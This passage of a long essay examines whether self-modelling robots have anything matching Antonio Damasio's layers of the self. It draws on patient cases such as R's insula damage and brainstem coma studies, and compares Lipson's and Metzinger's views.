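| R looked at faces without hair, clothes or background | He recognised himself in 8 of 16 pictures and never mistook anyone else for himself |
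| R tickled himself, and an experimenter tickled him | His own touch tickled less, as it does for healthy people |
| R moved a box on a screen while the computer took away control for part of the time | He judged how much control he had as well as healthy people did |
| R filled in a personality questionnaire twice, a year apart | His answers were about as stable as those of healthy people (0.75 against 0.71) |

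R also joked throughout a two-hour interview about the self. When the interviewer asked how much of his body he would have to lose before he lost his sense of self, he answered, "The brain."

R's autobiographical self is out of date. He describes himself as introverted, but his mother and sister say he is outgoing, which he became after the illness. He also insists that he can smell, although he has no sense of smell. When blindfolded, he couldn't identify a lemon under his nose, but once the blindfold came off, he said he could smell it. Philippi and colleagues attribute the outdated self-image to his amnesia. They suggest that he may not notice the missing sense of smell because the brain areas that would register its absence are gone.

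The tests are convincing evidence that R has a sense of self, but most of them have little to do with the body's interior. The mirror and photograph tests depend on sight, and the tickling and moving-box tests depend on touch and movement. A person who could not feel hunger or their own heartbeat might pass all of them.

An earlier experiment on R's awareness of his heartbeat is more relevant. The researchers gave him isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, and he could report the change. When they also numbed his skin, he could no longer feel his heart, even at high doses, whereas healthy participants still could. Healthy people therefore seem to feel a strong heartbeat by two routes, one through the skin and one that probably involves the insula. R has only the route through the skin. LB may have had only the other route during a seizure in which she could feel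 her heart but not a pinch.

The experiment suggests that R has lost part of his map of the interior. If the sense of self depended on feeling one's heart, numbing R's skin should have threatened his sense of self, but Philippi and colleagues mention no such effect. However, the heart is only one organ, and R's brain stem was still receiving signals from it whether or not he could feel it beating.

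In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) describe a patient in whom the same kind of infection had destroyed both insulae. They found all aspects of feeling intact, including feelings of the body and of emotion. They propose that the brain first produces basic feelings below the cortex, and that the cortex then repeats the underlying patterns and connects them with imagination and decision-making.

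Critics of the earlier work on R pointed out that he still has some tissue in his left insula. Philippi and colleagues replied that most of it looks abnormal on scans and that its activity is not coordinated with that of the areas a healthy insula works with. Other parts of R's brain may also have taken over the insula's role during the roughly three decades between his illness and the tests. However, his caregivers informally reported that he seemed basically self-aware within two weeks, which leaves little time for this. Even if other areas did take over, the insula would not be indispensable.

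### What the cortical maps may be for

R's case is a problem for Damasio's 1999 book, which lists the insula among the structures that the protoself requires. But in that book, Damasio had already described patients who kept their core self after losing the right hemisphere's map of the body.

One patient, DJ, was completely paralysed on the left side but said that her left arm was fine. When Damasio asked her to move it, she had to search for it, and she admitted that it didn't "seem to do much by itself" only after he insisted. This condition, called anosognosia, occurs after damage to the right insula, the nearby touch areas and the connections between them. Damasio rejects the idea that such patients are simply protecting themselves from bad news, because patients who are paralysed on the right side are usually well aware of it.

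Patients like DJ lack the feeling that would tell them about the paralysis. Even after they look at the motionless arm and agree that it doesn't move, they can deny the problem again a few minutes later. Damasio suggests that the brain needs the right hemisphere's integrated map to update autobiographical memory with recent changes in the body. Without it, the brain stem's simpler maps are enough to keep producing a core self, but the person's knowledge of their own body is out of date.

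This explanation fits DJ, LB and R, but it makes the theory harder to test. Damasio and Carvalho place the basis of feelings at all levels of the nervous system, from single neurons to the cortex. If a map at a lower level can always take over, damage to the cortex can't count against the claim that the self depends on the body's interior, and any evidence against that claim has to come from the brain stem.

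### Strokes in the brain stem

In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) studied MRI scans of 47 people who had had a brainstem stroke. They copied the outline of each person's damage onto images of a single reference brainstem to see where the damage overlapped.

Nine of the 47 people were in a coma, and all nine had damage to the tegmentum, the inner region of the brain stem that contains many of its nuclei. In seven of them, the damage was mostly on both sides. Of the 38 people who were not in a coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum, and the other nine had only a very small area of damage on one side. In four people, damage to the pons, the middle part of the brain stem, was enough to cause a coma without any damage to the midbrain above it.

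A few millimetres of damage here can cause a coma, whereas R remained conscious after losing almost the whole insula. Damasio's theory predicts this, because the area where the damage overlapped most contains the parabrachial nucleus, which receives signals from the body's interior. Four of the nine people in a coma also lost control of their body temperature, a basic part of homeostasis. They developed a very high temperature without having an infection, and died.

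But the same area contains the locus coeruleus and some of the raphe nuclei, which help keep the brain awake, as well as the nerve fibres between all these nuclei. The study therefore can't separate the effects of losing the map from those of losing wakefulness. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* attributes coma to combined damage across the arousal network, an explanation that doesn't require a protoself. The fatal temperatures don't settle this either, since neighbouring structures can fail together without depending on each other.

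A clean test of Damasio's theory would need someone with damage only to the nuclei that map the body's interior. Philippi and colleagues list these as the parabrachial nucleus, the nucleus tractus solitarius and the periaqueductal gray, and distinguish them from the nuclei traditionally associated with wakefulness. If Damasio is right, this person would be awake but have no sense of self. A stroke is very unlikely to damage only these small nuclei on both sides, and the person might not survive if it did, because they help to regulate breathing and blood pressure.

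The evidence is biased because people can live for decades without proprioception and describe the loss to researchers, while people who lose the brain stem's map of their interior may die or be unable to speak. The interior would look more important than the limbs even if it contributed nothing special to the self, because it is more important for staying alive.

Philippi and colleagues mention children with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of their cortex but still show basic emotions and apparently some self-awareness. This suggests that the brain stem can do a lot alone, but the children can't describe what they experience. H.M., who became severely amnesic after surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides, rarely commented on pain, hunger or thirst. Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) tested him to find out why, and titled their paper *Diminished ability to interpret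 and report internal states*. That problem is not the same as having lost the map of those states.

Together, these cases support a weaker claim than Damasio's. A sense of self can survive without current signals from most of the limbs, or without most of the insula. It is still unknown whether it can survive in someone who is awake but has no map of the interior at any level.

### Do the two maps affect each other?

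In these patients, the two maps seem separate, as if damage could remove one and leave the other. In a healthy brain, though, the state of the body's interior might affect whether a limb feels like one's own.

People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs, usually on the left, belongs to somebody else. Dieguez and Lopez (2017), in *The bodily self*, retell the case of a patient who wrote to a nurse accusing her of taking the patient's arm and demanding it back. Another patient admitted that the limbs looked like his own but said, "my eyes and my feelings don't agree, and I must believe my feelings". Such patients often have damage to the insula, among many other areas. Dieguez and Lopez suggest that the delusion comes partly from a conflict between what patients see and the signals they get from their joints, balance organs and interior.

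One piece of evidence for this is that stimulating the balance organs, by running warm or cold water into the ear, can weaken the delusion. This shows that ownership of a limb depends on more than the limb's own signals, but not that it depends on the body's interior in particular. R has lost nearly all of his insula and showed no sign of such a delusion in Philippi and colleagues' tests, so insula damage alone is probably not enough to cause it.

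Tsakiris and colleagues (2011) asked healthy participants to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, and then tested them with the rubber hand illusion. People who counted less accurately had a stronger illusion. They may rely more on what they see because they get less information from inside their bodies.

The usual score for counting heartbeats is

accuracy = 1 − |beats recorded − beats counted| / beats recorded

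Suppose a person's heart beats 66 times in a minute. If they feel and count half of the beats, they score 0.5. If they feel nothing and count the seconds instead, they reach 60 and score 1 − 6/66 ≈ 0.91. A high score can therefore come from guessing. When Desmedt and colleagues (2018) told participants to count only the beats they felt, scores fell sharply.

Later studies by Crucianelli and colleagues (2018) and Horváth and colleagues (2020) found no reliable link between heartbeat counting and the rubber hand illusion. But among the 60 students Horváth and colleagues tested, those who judged the angle of their own elbow more consistently were less prone to the illusion. If that result holds up, good information about the body's frame, rather than its interior, protects people from mistaking a rubber hand for their own.

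Two experiments from 2013 avoid the counting problem by changing what people see. Suzuki and colleagues showed participants a virtual copy of their hand through a headset and made its colour pulse either in or out of time with their heartbeat. When the pulses were in time, participants felt more strongly that the virtual hand was theirs and misjudged the position of their real hand more. Aspell and colleagues tested the whole body by showing participants live video of their own back with a flashing outline around it. When the flashes matched their heartbeat, participants identified more with the body in the video and felt touches on their back as closer to that body.

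Aspell and colleagues didn't tell participants that the flashes were related to their heart, so conscious reasoning is unlikely to explain the result. The brain seems to compare the timing of the heartbeat with what the eyes see, and to use the match to identify its own body. The experiments were small and bear only on what Liang calls self-as-object.

R's heartbeat test raises another problem. He could feel his heart only through his skin, so part of what people feel as a heartbeat is touch, as the chest moves with each beat. The 2013 illusions might then work by matching sight with touch, like the ordinary rubber hand illusion. Repeating them with participants whose skin is numb would help show whether signals from the interior have an influence of their own.

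## Which layer of Damasio's self, if any, does a robot's body model match?

None of the robots' models matches a whole layer of Damasio's self. The closest match is a model built from tilt and joint signals, which resembles the part of the protoself that maps posture and balance. A model built from camera images is a weaker match, because Damasio treats the sight of one's own body as a map of an object. Neither kind of model is a core self or an autobiographical self, although some robots have components those layers would need.

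This conclusion applies only to Damasio's theory. Under another theory, self-modelling may still be "a primitive form of self-awareness", as Lipson calls it in Columbia Engineering's announcement of the 2022 arm.

### Five tests for a protoself

Damasio's descriptions of the protoself suggest five questions to ask about any map of a body:

1. Does it cover the body's internal condition, its frame, or both?
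2. Through which channel does the information arrive?
3. Does the map stay tied to one body, whatever happens around it?
4. Does it belong to the machinery that regulates the body?
5. Do some of the states it covers threaten the body's survival?

The questions about regulation and survival can have different answers. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but would still work if the room got cold. A fuel gauge measures the fuel a car needs to run but does nothing to refill the tank.

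The robots' models cover the frame or part of it. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* lists loose cables, overheating and hardware damage as reasons why a motor might fail. The model registers all three as a joint that doesn't respond to commands, so it can register a result of overheating but not the heat itself. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave their models more inputs: the speed and position of each motor, the body's velocity in three directions, and its roll and pitch. They chose these because real robots commonly have sensors for them. Many robots can also measure their battery's voltage, but this was not an input, presumably because it does little to predict the next movement.

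The sensory channels differ more from robot to robot. De Preester (2008), in *Body Image and the Visceral Dimension*, points out that in Damasio's scheme the signals from muscles and joints fall between the inner and outer senses, since they carry information about the body and also help to describe the world. Interoception does not have this double function, and she describes its relation to outside objects as mainly emotional. A robot's joint encoders and tilt sensors correspond to the muscle and joint signals, and its cameras correspond to the outer senses. Nothing in these models corresponds to interoception.

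Damasio contrasts the brain regions that can map only the body with others that are "free to roam over the world". A camera is like the second group because it can record things other than the robot, whereas a joint encoder measures only the robot's own joints. In the experiments, the camera images were tied to one particular robot by the way the engineers arranged the laboratory. For the 2022 arm, they discarded everything outside a boundary they had set in advance, so a visitor's hand inside the boundary would presumably have become part of the robot's recorded shape. Hu and colleagues removed whatever stayed still from their images, which worked because the robot was the only thing moving in front of the camera.

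Homeostasis keeps the body near a target state by changing the body itself. A self-modelling robot instead corrects its model to match the body it has. When a person cuts a finger, the blood clots and the skin closes. When the 2006 robot lost part of a leg, it revised its model to match the damage but did not repair the leg.

Two features of Hu and colleagues' arm look a little like regulation. While collecting data, the arm stopped moving in a direction if a joint failed to reach its target within a second, which the engineers took as a sign of a collision. If several sets of joint angles would put the gripper on a target, the planner chose the one that needed the least movement, partly to save energy and reduce wear. Both rules protect the arm, but neither uses a measurement of energy or wear. They are also separate from the learned model, which would make the same predictions without them.

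The models contain no standard of what is good or bad for a robot's survival. Kwiatkowski and colleagues taught simulated robots to walk by rewarding forward speed and to jump by rewarding upward speed. A robot could switch tasks without collecting new data or changing its self-model. The engineers chose both rewards and could just as easily have rewarded falling over. A person who runs short of oxygen doesn't need anyone to supply a goal. In Nautilus' 2026 interview, Damasio explains that the brain stem detects the shortage and also produces the agitation that may get the person to air.

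The table shows the results of the five tests for the robots and, for comparison, for three maps that people have. The date for Hu and colleagues' arm, 2025, is the year the paper on it appeared in a journal.

| Map | Content | Channel | Tied to one body? | Regulates that body? | Covers threatening states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's interior | Chemistry and organs | Interoception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
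| A person's frame | Posture, balance, limb layout | Proprioception, balance organs | Yes | Partly, for example by keeping it upright | A few, such as an overstretched joint |
| A person's sight of their own arm | Surface and position | Exteroception | No | No | Only indirectly, such as a visible wound |
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Limb sizes and layout | Tilt sensors, motor commands | Yes, if the sensors were on board | No | No |
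| Arm, 2019 | Gripper position | Records of its own movements | Unclear | No | No |
| Arm, 2022 | Whole surface | Five cameras in training, encoders in use | Only through the encoders | No | No |
| Arm, 2025 | Whole surface | One camera in training, encoders throughout | Only through the encoders | No | No |

All four robots fail the regulation and survival tests, but the human frame doesn't do well on them either. Hardly any ordinary posture is dangerous, and much of what people do with their limbs is unrelated to staying alive. If every part of the protoself had to pass all five tests, most of the frame would be excluded. The robots' failures therefore count against calling their models complete protoselves, but they don't rule out a match with the frame. Whether the models match it depends on content, channel and the tie to one body.

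### Why tilt sensors come closer than cameras

The 2006 robot does best on these three. It used tilt readings to work out the layout of its limbs. Damasio's protoself includes both the balance system, which senses tilt in humans, and the body's frame, so the robot's input and its finished model both have counterparts there.

The match still has limits. The robot used its joint sensors only to check that the motors had moved as commanded. If an external camera measured the tilt, as Koos and colleagues state, that information came from outside the body. The model also describes the body's lasting structure, whereas the protoself tracks the body's current state from moment to moment.

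De Preester explains that Damasio also distinguished "on-line" maps of what is happening in the body now from lasting, "off-line" maps of what the body is usually like. His evidence for off-line maps was the phantom limb. People who have lost an arm can still feel it, though it sends no signals, because the brain keeps an outdated map of it. The 2006 robot's model is much more like an off-line map. After losing part of its leg, the robot kept planning with a model that included the missing part until it finished searching for a new one.

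According to De Preester, Damasio thought that off-line maps probably come from the muscles, joints and internal organs. A camera-based model stores similar information about the body's shape, but gets it from outside the body. Hoffmann thinks the models that engineers write to guide a robot's actions still have much in common with the brain's "what" pathways, which deal with the identity of objects, because engineers construct them from the outside. A network that learns a robot's shape from five surrounding cameras also relies on an outside view, even though nobody writes the geometry by hand.

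Damasio's anatomy supports the same conclusion. He lists the early visual areas among the structures that the protoself doesn't need, and a person can lose them without losing core consciousness. If the 2022 model had a counterpart in the brain, that counterpart would have learned mostly from input arriving through those areas.

A good objection to this is that if people use sight to build the map that guides their movements, it seems unfair to disqualify a robot for doing the same. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on body maps in people and machines, and lists vision along with touch and proprioception as a source of the human body schema. It also notes that how a limb looks can change how long it feels and where it seems to be.

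But a map can guide movement without belonging to the protoself, as Damasio's exclusion of the cerebellum implies. Humans also add sight to their body map late. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a fetus starts to move at seven or eight weeks, touch is the first sense to develop, and the fetus often touches its own mouth and feet in the womb. A baby has therefore felt itself move for months before it first sees its hand, and people who are blind from birth never add sight to the map. The camera-based arms get information about their shape only from pictures.

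These arms have more than a picture of themselves. The 2022 network learned the robot's shape from cameras, but after training, the only information it receives about the robot is its joint angles. These come from encoders, which are proprioceptive. The arm therefore has the live part of a frame map, its current posture, attached to a stored model of the kind one might have of any object.

Hoffmann compares robots to Ian Waterman, because both rely on an explicit, accurate model of the body and lack the implicit one that guides most people's movements. Unlike Waterman, the 2022 arm can move without watching itself. But Waterman still has his temperature sense, hunger and heartbeat, which on Damasio's theory are a large part of why he never lost his sense of self.

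### Swapping models and crossing gauges

A thought experiment helps judge how closely a robot's body model is tied to one body. Suppose a factory builds two identical robot arms, A and B. Engineers train a visual model on camera images of B, then copy it to A, which has never moved. A can now plan its movements as well as if it had learned the model from its own body.

This works because the network's distance function f depends only on the point x and the joint angles q. If the arms have the same shape, then

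f_A(x, q) = f_B(x, q)

for every point and every posture. Nothing in the function refers to A or B. The model is accurate for every arm of that design, and it becomes a model of A's body only because A's software uses it.

Hu and colleagues have already done something close to swapping one arm for another. To imitate damage, they fitted a bent link to their second robot arm, and their technical drawings show the result as a third arm. The training procedure is the same for an arm that has bent and for a different arm put in its place. In both cases, the pictures stop matching the predictions, and the network adjusts until they match again.

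Now suppose that A and B are mobile robots, each with a 100 watt-hour battery, and that a technician has crossed the wires of their battery gauges, so each gauge shows the other robot's charge. Each robot returns to its charger when its gauge falls to 20%. A uses 50 watts while working, and B uses 5 watts while idling. After 96 minutes, A's battery is down to 20%, but B goes to recharge instead, with 92% of its charge left. A keeps working until its battery is empty at two hours, because its gauge never falls below about 92%.

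This comparison is between a stored model of shape and a live reading of the interior, so it doesn't show that a map of the interior belongs to one particular body in a way that a map of shape does not. Swapping live readings of posture also causes errors. Suppose both robots have the two-segment arm, with a level upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 20 cm. If A's elbow is at a right angle but A receives the reading from B's straight elbow, A's software places the hand about 28 cm from where it is. A stored model of how quickly the battery drains under different loads, however, could pass from A to B without harm.

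The two cases differ because one involves standing knowledge and the other current information. Standing knowledge, whether about shape or charge, is interchangeable between identical bodies, but current information is not. If a surgeon could exchange identical twins' brain records of how long their arms are, each record would work equally well in the other twin. So the fact that a model would work equally well in another robot does not exclude it from the frame part of a protoself.

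The swap still counts against a match between these robots and the protoself, because the protoself is mainly a map of the body's current state. In each robot, the part its makers call a self-model can be swapped, while the encoder readings are tied to one body. Practically every industrial arm has such readings, with or without a learned model.

Charge and shape also seem to differ in a way unrelated to swapping, although it is harder to say how fundamental this difference is. A wrong shape model can cause serious failures. Columbia Engineering gives the example of a robot that takes its arm to be shorter than it is and could hit a bystander. A walking robot whose model has the wrong leg length could fall down a flight of stairs and destroy itself, so errors about shape can threaten a robot's survival, as errors about charge can.

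An inaccurate body model and a low battery cause harm in different ways, however. A mistaken arm length does damage only if there is something to hit or somewhere to fall, so a robot in an empty room could have the length wrong for years without harm. Its battery would still run down there, because charge itself has to stay above a limit, whereas arm length matters only through what the arm does. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a broken neck is a fault of the frame and can kill a person directly. But it holds for the ordinary range of postures, which is what the robots' models cover.

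### The argument against a match

The case against calling any of these models a protoself can be put as a short argument:

1. A protoself maps the interior of an organism, whatever else it maps.
2. A protoself belongs to the machinery that keeps the organism alive.
3. The robots' learned models don't map an interior and don't belong to such machinery.
4. So the robots' learned models are not protoselves.

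Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and each has a weak point.

Damasio has included the body's frame in the protoself since 1999, so a model of the frame is part of what he described. This is why the 2006 robot gets a partial match. An opponent of premise 1 can raise this as an objection, but it is compatible with the conclusion, which is only that the robot lacks a complete protoself.

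Damasio's reasons for putting the interior first are thin, since in 1999 they rested largely on patient LB, and the opponent might object to this. But premise 1 requires only that the interior be included, not that it matter more than the limbs. To refute the premise, the opponent would have to show that a map of the frame alone could support a sense of self. The little evidence there is suggests otherwise. The man with epilepsy who drank his coffee during a seizure seems to have had a working map of his limbs and no sense of self.

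Premise 1 is also nearly true by definition, so the argument can show only that the robots don't have what Damasio calls a protoself, not that he chose the right foundation for a self.

Premise 2 is more open to dispute, partly because of Damasio's own writing. In 2003, he suggested that grounding a self is a second use of maps that evolved to regulate life. If so, a map might ground a self without regulating life. An engineer could reuse a map built for planning movements, as long as it was constant and always about the same body. An encoder-fed model of a robot's shape meets both conditions.

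Damasio's later work answers this better. It holds that consciousness comes from homeostatic feelings such as hunger and thirst, which a map that regulates nothing would not produce. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend on his 2026 view than on his 2003 view, but it now depends on his explanation of feelings, one of the most contested parts of the theory.

Functionalists are likely to dispute premise 3. They define a mental state by the role it plays, whatever it is made of, so they can accept a protoself made of software and could argue that the robots' models already have the right role. De Preester describes the represented body, in Damasio's theory, as the yardstick for a person's picture of the world. The 2022 model partly serves as a yardstick when the planner queries it to find out whether a block is in the way. The planner represents the block as an obstacle only in relation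 to the robot's own body. In a simulated test with 100 targets, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

This is a real similarity, but if the yardstick role were enough for a protoself, most industrial robots would have had one for decades. A factory arm whose engineers typed in its measurements checks for collisions in the same way, so learning would add nothing. Functionalists can avoid this result by describing the role more fully, to include keeping the body's condition within limits. Functionalism would still allow a robot to have a protoself, but the present models don't play this fuller role, so premise 3 stands.

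### Does detecting damage amount to a core self?

A robot that detects damage registers a change in its own body, but this isn't enough for Damasio's core self, which also requires the brain to represent the object that caused the change.

The 2022 arm has several of the ingredients, because its software has information about the body before a change, the body after it, and how much the two differ. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* describes a comparison between two errors for the same joint angles. The software measures the gap between the model's prediction and an earlier observation of the intact body, then the gap between the same prediction and the current body. A large difference between the two errors indicates that something has changed.

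The robot's software does not represent what caused the change in its body. A falling tool, a careless technician or a worn-out cable could all produce the same error. When the engineers attached a plastic stick, an object did alter the robot's body, but retraining just made the stick part of the model. The software never represented the stick and the arm as separate things, or the stick's effect on the arm.

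A mismatch doesn't even show that the body has changed. If a robot's left and right legs are 20 cm apart and the left ones have worn down by 2 cm, its body tilts left by about 5.7° (the angle whose tangent is 2/20). A robot with unworn legs would tilt by the same amount on a floor with that slope. In the pedestrian's terms, the floor is an object acting on the organism, while the worn legs are a change in the organism itself. The robot can't distinguish the two from one tilt reading, but it could by turning to face the other way. A slope would then tip it to its right, while worn legs would still tip it to its left.

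The 2006 robot chose informative actions, so it would make a test like this if its candidate models included sloping floors. Those models varied only the body, so the robot would have mistaken a slope for a deformity in its body.

Damasio counts a toothache as an object, so perhaps the robot's damage could itself be the object. The 2006 robot then comes closest to having what a core self needs, because an unexpected result makes it concentrate on actions that would reveal what has changed, much as a toothache takes over a person's attention. But a toothache also changes the rest of the person, for example by tensing the jaw and speeding up the heart, and in Damasio's theory the core self arises from the brain's map of those changes. The robot's tests lead only to a new list of limb sizes, with no further map of how the damage is affecting it.

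Avoiding an obstacle fits Damasio's account better than detecting damage does, because an obstacle is clearly an object. When a robot steers its arm around a block, the block changes what the body does, and the encoders record the changed posture. This provides all the first-order parts of the account: the posture before, the block, and the posture after. An engineer could add the missing second-order map with a few lines of code that write these three to a file in the right order.

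Hardly anyone would say that this file gives the robot a core self. Damasio could point out that the second-order map also has to strengthen the image of the object and produce a feeling of knowing, and the file does neither. A program could do the first by pointing the camera at the block for longer. Nobody knows how to program the feeling, and Searle thought the theory failed to explain it in people. A robot can easily have the structural part of the core self, so that part can't be what separates things that have a core self from things that don't.

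### Telling its own movements from other movements

Some robots can pick out their own bodies in a camera image without paint or a plain background. The usual method works because a robot's hand moves when its motors receive commands, while other things move at other times. The robot makes random movements, and software tracks points in the video and scores each one by how well the commands predict its motion.

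A small example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a robot sends ten random commands, each moving its hand left or right. The camera is imperfect, so a point on the robot's hand appears to move in the commanded direction with a probability of 0.9. A point on a person's hand moves independently and matches the command half the time. If a certain point matches on nine of the ten commands, the probability of that exact record is

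0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387 if the point belongs to the robot

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 if it belongs to the person

The record is about 40 times as likely if the point belongs to the robot as if it doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the point is on the robot's hand is now nearly 98%. The same calculation works for a reflection, so a robot of this kind could identify its own arm in a mirror.

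Nguyen and colleagues connect this ability with the minimal self, the basic sense of being a self before any reflection or memory. It consists of a sense of agency (being the one who causes an action) and a sense of ownership (being the one who undergoes an experience). Infants develop both in their first months, partly by noticing that what they see matches what they feel their limbs doing.

In one respect, a self-detecting robot's software represents causation better than Damasio's second-order map does. The map records only a sequence of events, so it can't distinguish a car that makes a pedestrian's heart pound from one that is there by coincidence. A robot that moves at random and observes what follows is running an experiment, which can separate causes from coincidences.

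But this doesn't match the core self, which depends on what an object does to the organism. The robot learns the reverse, which is what it does to the things in front of the camera. The result is also only a label on part of an image. The label is relevant to agency, because it identifies the movements that the robot's commands produce, but not to ownership in Nguyen and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't require the robot to undergo anything.

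The label can also be wrong. A person who copied the robot's movements accurately enough would get the same score as the robot's own hand, unless the program also checked for the short delay that copying involves. A second robot wired to the same commands would show no delay, so the program would label both arms as the robot's own. People can make this kind of error too, as the rubber hand illusion shows. But a person who mistakes a rubber hand for their own still feels hunger and breathlessness from only one body, and these feelings help support their sense of which body is theirs.

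### Are stored models or simulated futures memories of a life?

An autobiographical self needs a past and usually has expectations about the future. The robots have something that corresponds to each.

A robot's old body models are its record of the past. After its leg was damaged, the 2006 robot began its search for a new model from the best model of its intact body, so its earlier body influenced what it learned next. An engineer could also save every version. Models from before an accident, from when the robot had a short leg, and from after the repair would, in order, form a history of its body.

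A folder of X-rays, however, doesn't record where the accident happened, what the patient was doing or how it affected them later, so it isn't a memory of breaking a leg. Damasio's tennis player with the sore elbow remembers an event and changes plans because of it. The robot's old models contain no such events, and they stop influencing its plans once a newer model replaces them. Retraining a network also overwrites the numbers that made up the earlier version, so the old model is lost unless somebody saves a copy.

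Simulated futures look more promising. Kwiatkowski and colleagues let a learning program practise inside a self-model instead of on the robot. The program chooses an action from a starting state, the self-model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat until the episode ends. They trained the self-models on up to 100,000 recorded steps and the learning programs on up to a million. A program can therefore learn mostly from movements the robot never made, much as a person might rehearse a dive in their head many times before making it.

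Yet these futures belong to a body without a personal history. Every episode starts from a reset state, so the program carries no memory of events from one episode to the next. After a million steps, it walks better but contains no record of any particular fall, just as most adults can walk but don't remember learning to. By contrast, someone who thinks about next summer's holiday takes it to be their own future, and their plans depend on whom they married, what they can afford and how they felt on the last one.

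Two identical robots could exchange self-models and each would simulate the same futures as before, whereas even twins with identical bodies who exchanged autobiographical memories would each be badly wrong about their own past.

An engineer could probably build a robot that stores each event with the date, the robot's posture and battery charge, the objects nearby and what went wrong, and that consults these entries before repeating a task. This record would be more like an autobiography than anything in the self-models. On Damasio's account, the robot would still need a core self to make the entries into memories that belong to someone. That core self would in turn need a protoself for the remembered events to act on, and these robots' models contain no map of the robot's interior.

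## Do other theories give these robots a self?

Some theories do, because their criteria are weaker than Damasio's. Hod Lipson counts a robot as slightly self-aware if it can simulate its own body. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks the four-legged robot from 2006 has a model of itself but no experience of being anyone. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, like Damasio, starts from the regulation of a living body, and a model of limbs does not regulate one.

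### Lipson's definition

"A system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware," Lipson says in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019). The degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. A robot that predicts where its hand will go is therefore self-aware to a small degree, far below human self-reflection.

One advantage of this definition is that engineers can measure what it refers to. Lipson says that after the engineers attached the deformed part to the 2019 arm, the arm's usual error of about four centimetres could grow to 16. He says correcting the model took only about 10% of the original period of random movement.

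But the definition also covers machines other than Lipson's. He compares learned models with ones that engineers write by hand, and a factory arm with a hand-written model can also simulate itself. If self-awareness is measured by the model's accuracy, the factory arm may be more self-aware than the 2019 arm, and may become more so whenever a technician recalibrates it. Lipson could add that the robot must learn the model on its own, but then self-awareness would depend on where the model came from as well as what the robot can do with it.

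Whether a robot counts as more self-aware also depends on which error is measured. In Chen and Tan's test on a real arm, the learned model predicted the gripper's position better than the engineers' model but was worse for reaching targets, so either model could make the arm count as more self-aware.

Lipson claims that self-models help robots plan and adapt to damage, and experiments support this for at least some robots and tasks. His claim about experience is more ambitious. The San Juan Daily Star's *'Consciousness' in robots was once taboo. Now it's the last word*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times article, reports that he wants to build conscious robots and that his criterion for consciousness is the ability to imagine oneself in the future.

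The experiments don't test that criterion. They measure position errors, image similarity and task success, and a robot could score equally well on all three whether or not it felt anything. Lipson is fairly open about the gap. In 2019 he called it "completely a leap of faith" to believe that his work on modelling bodies and thought processes would lead to human-level cognition. In Columbia Engineering's 2022 announcement he described the arm's self-awareness as "trivial compared to that of humans".

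He also conjectures, in Columbia Engineering's account of the 2019 arm, that self-awareness may have evolved in humans because modelling oneself is an advantage. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that self-models help more in robots with more joints, which fits this conjecture because animals have complicated bodies. Such an advantage would explain why evolution favoured body models, but not why having one should feel like something.

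The philosopher Susan Schneider makes this distinction in Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026). The story is about robot arms in Switzerland that watch a person toss a ball into a container, copy the action with their differently built bodies, and can pass the skill to other robots. Schneider calls the learning impressive but says it doesn't imply "inner awareness in the sense that biological beings have it".

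Lipson has not become more cautious in his public statements. Columbia Engineering announced the single-camera model in 2025 and called its ability "Kinematic Self-Awareness". In the announcement, Lipson claimed that being able to picture one's own future removes any limit on what one can do. The word "kinematic" usefully limits the claim of self-awareness to geometry and movement.

### A self that makes no predictions

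Lipson's latest research on the self defines it differently. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) look for the part of a robot's controller that changes least as the robot learns new tasks. They reason that the self is what stays the same throughout a robot's experience.

They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated the cycle. After each stage, they grouped the neurons that tended to be active together and checked which groups persisted when the task changed. They called the largest group in each layer the "self". It was more stable than the other neurons by an average of 16.9 percentage points on their persistence score. In robots that only learned to walk, the difference was much weaker.

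When the robot learned a new behaviour, it did better if the researchers froze the stable group than if they froze an equally large group of task-related neurons. Disabling the stable group also did more harm than disabling the task-related group. The researchers found the same kind of stable group in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm.

This is good evidence that the controller keeps something reusable, but weaker evidence that it keeps information about the body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues argue that the agent is the only thing common to every task. But a simulated robot presumably walks, turns and hops under the same gravity and on the same kind of floor, so the stable neurons might encode those instead. Changing the robot's legs but not gravity, and then doing the reverse, would help distinguish these explanations.

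Damasio also looks for the self in whatever stays constant while experience changes. However, the stable neurons are part of a controller that produces movements, and the robot has no separate model that predicts what its body will do. A robot could therefore have a self in the 2026 paper's sense without the self-simulation Lipson required in 2019. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues say they are not claiming consciousness.

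### Metzinger's three orders of embodiment

Metzinger denies that selves exist as things. What exists, in his view, is the experience of being a self, which arises when part of a system's model of itself becomes conscious. In Metzinger (2006), in *Reply to Gallagher*, he distinguishes three ways of having a body:

- First-order embodiment is intelligent behaviour that comes from a body's physical build and its interaction with its surroundings, without explicit computation. Metzinger's example is the gait of a walking machine called Tarry II. The elasticity of human tendons does similar work.
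- Second-order embodiment requires a single, coherent model of oneself as an agent with a body. The system's use of this model also has to help explain its intelligent behaviour.
- Third-order embodiment adds experience. The system consciously feels itself to be a body, as people do when they are awake or dreaming, and as an orangutan may when it swings between branches.

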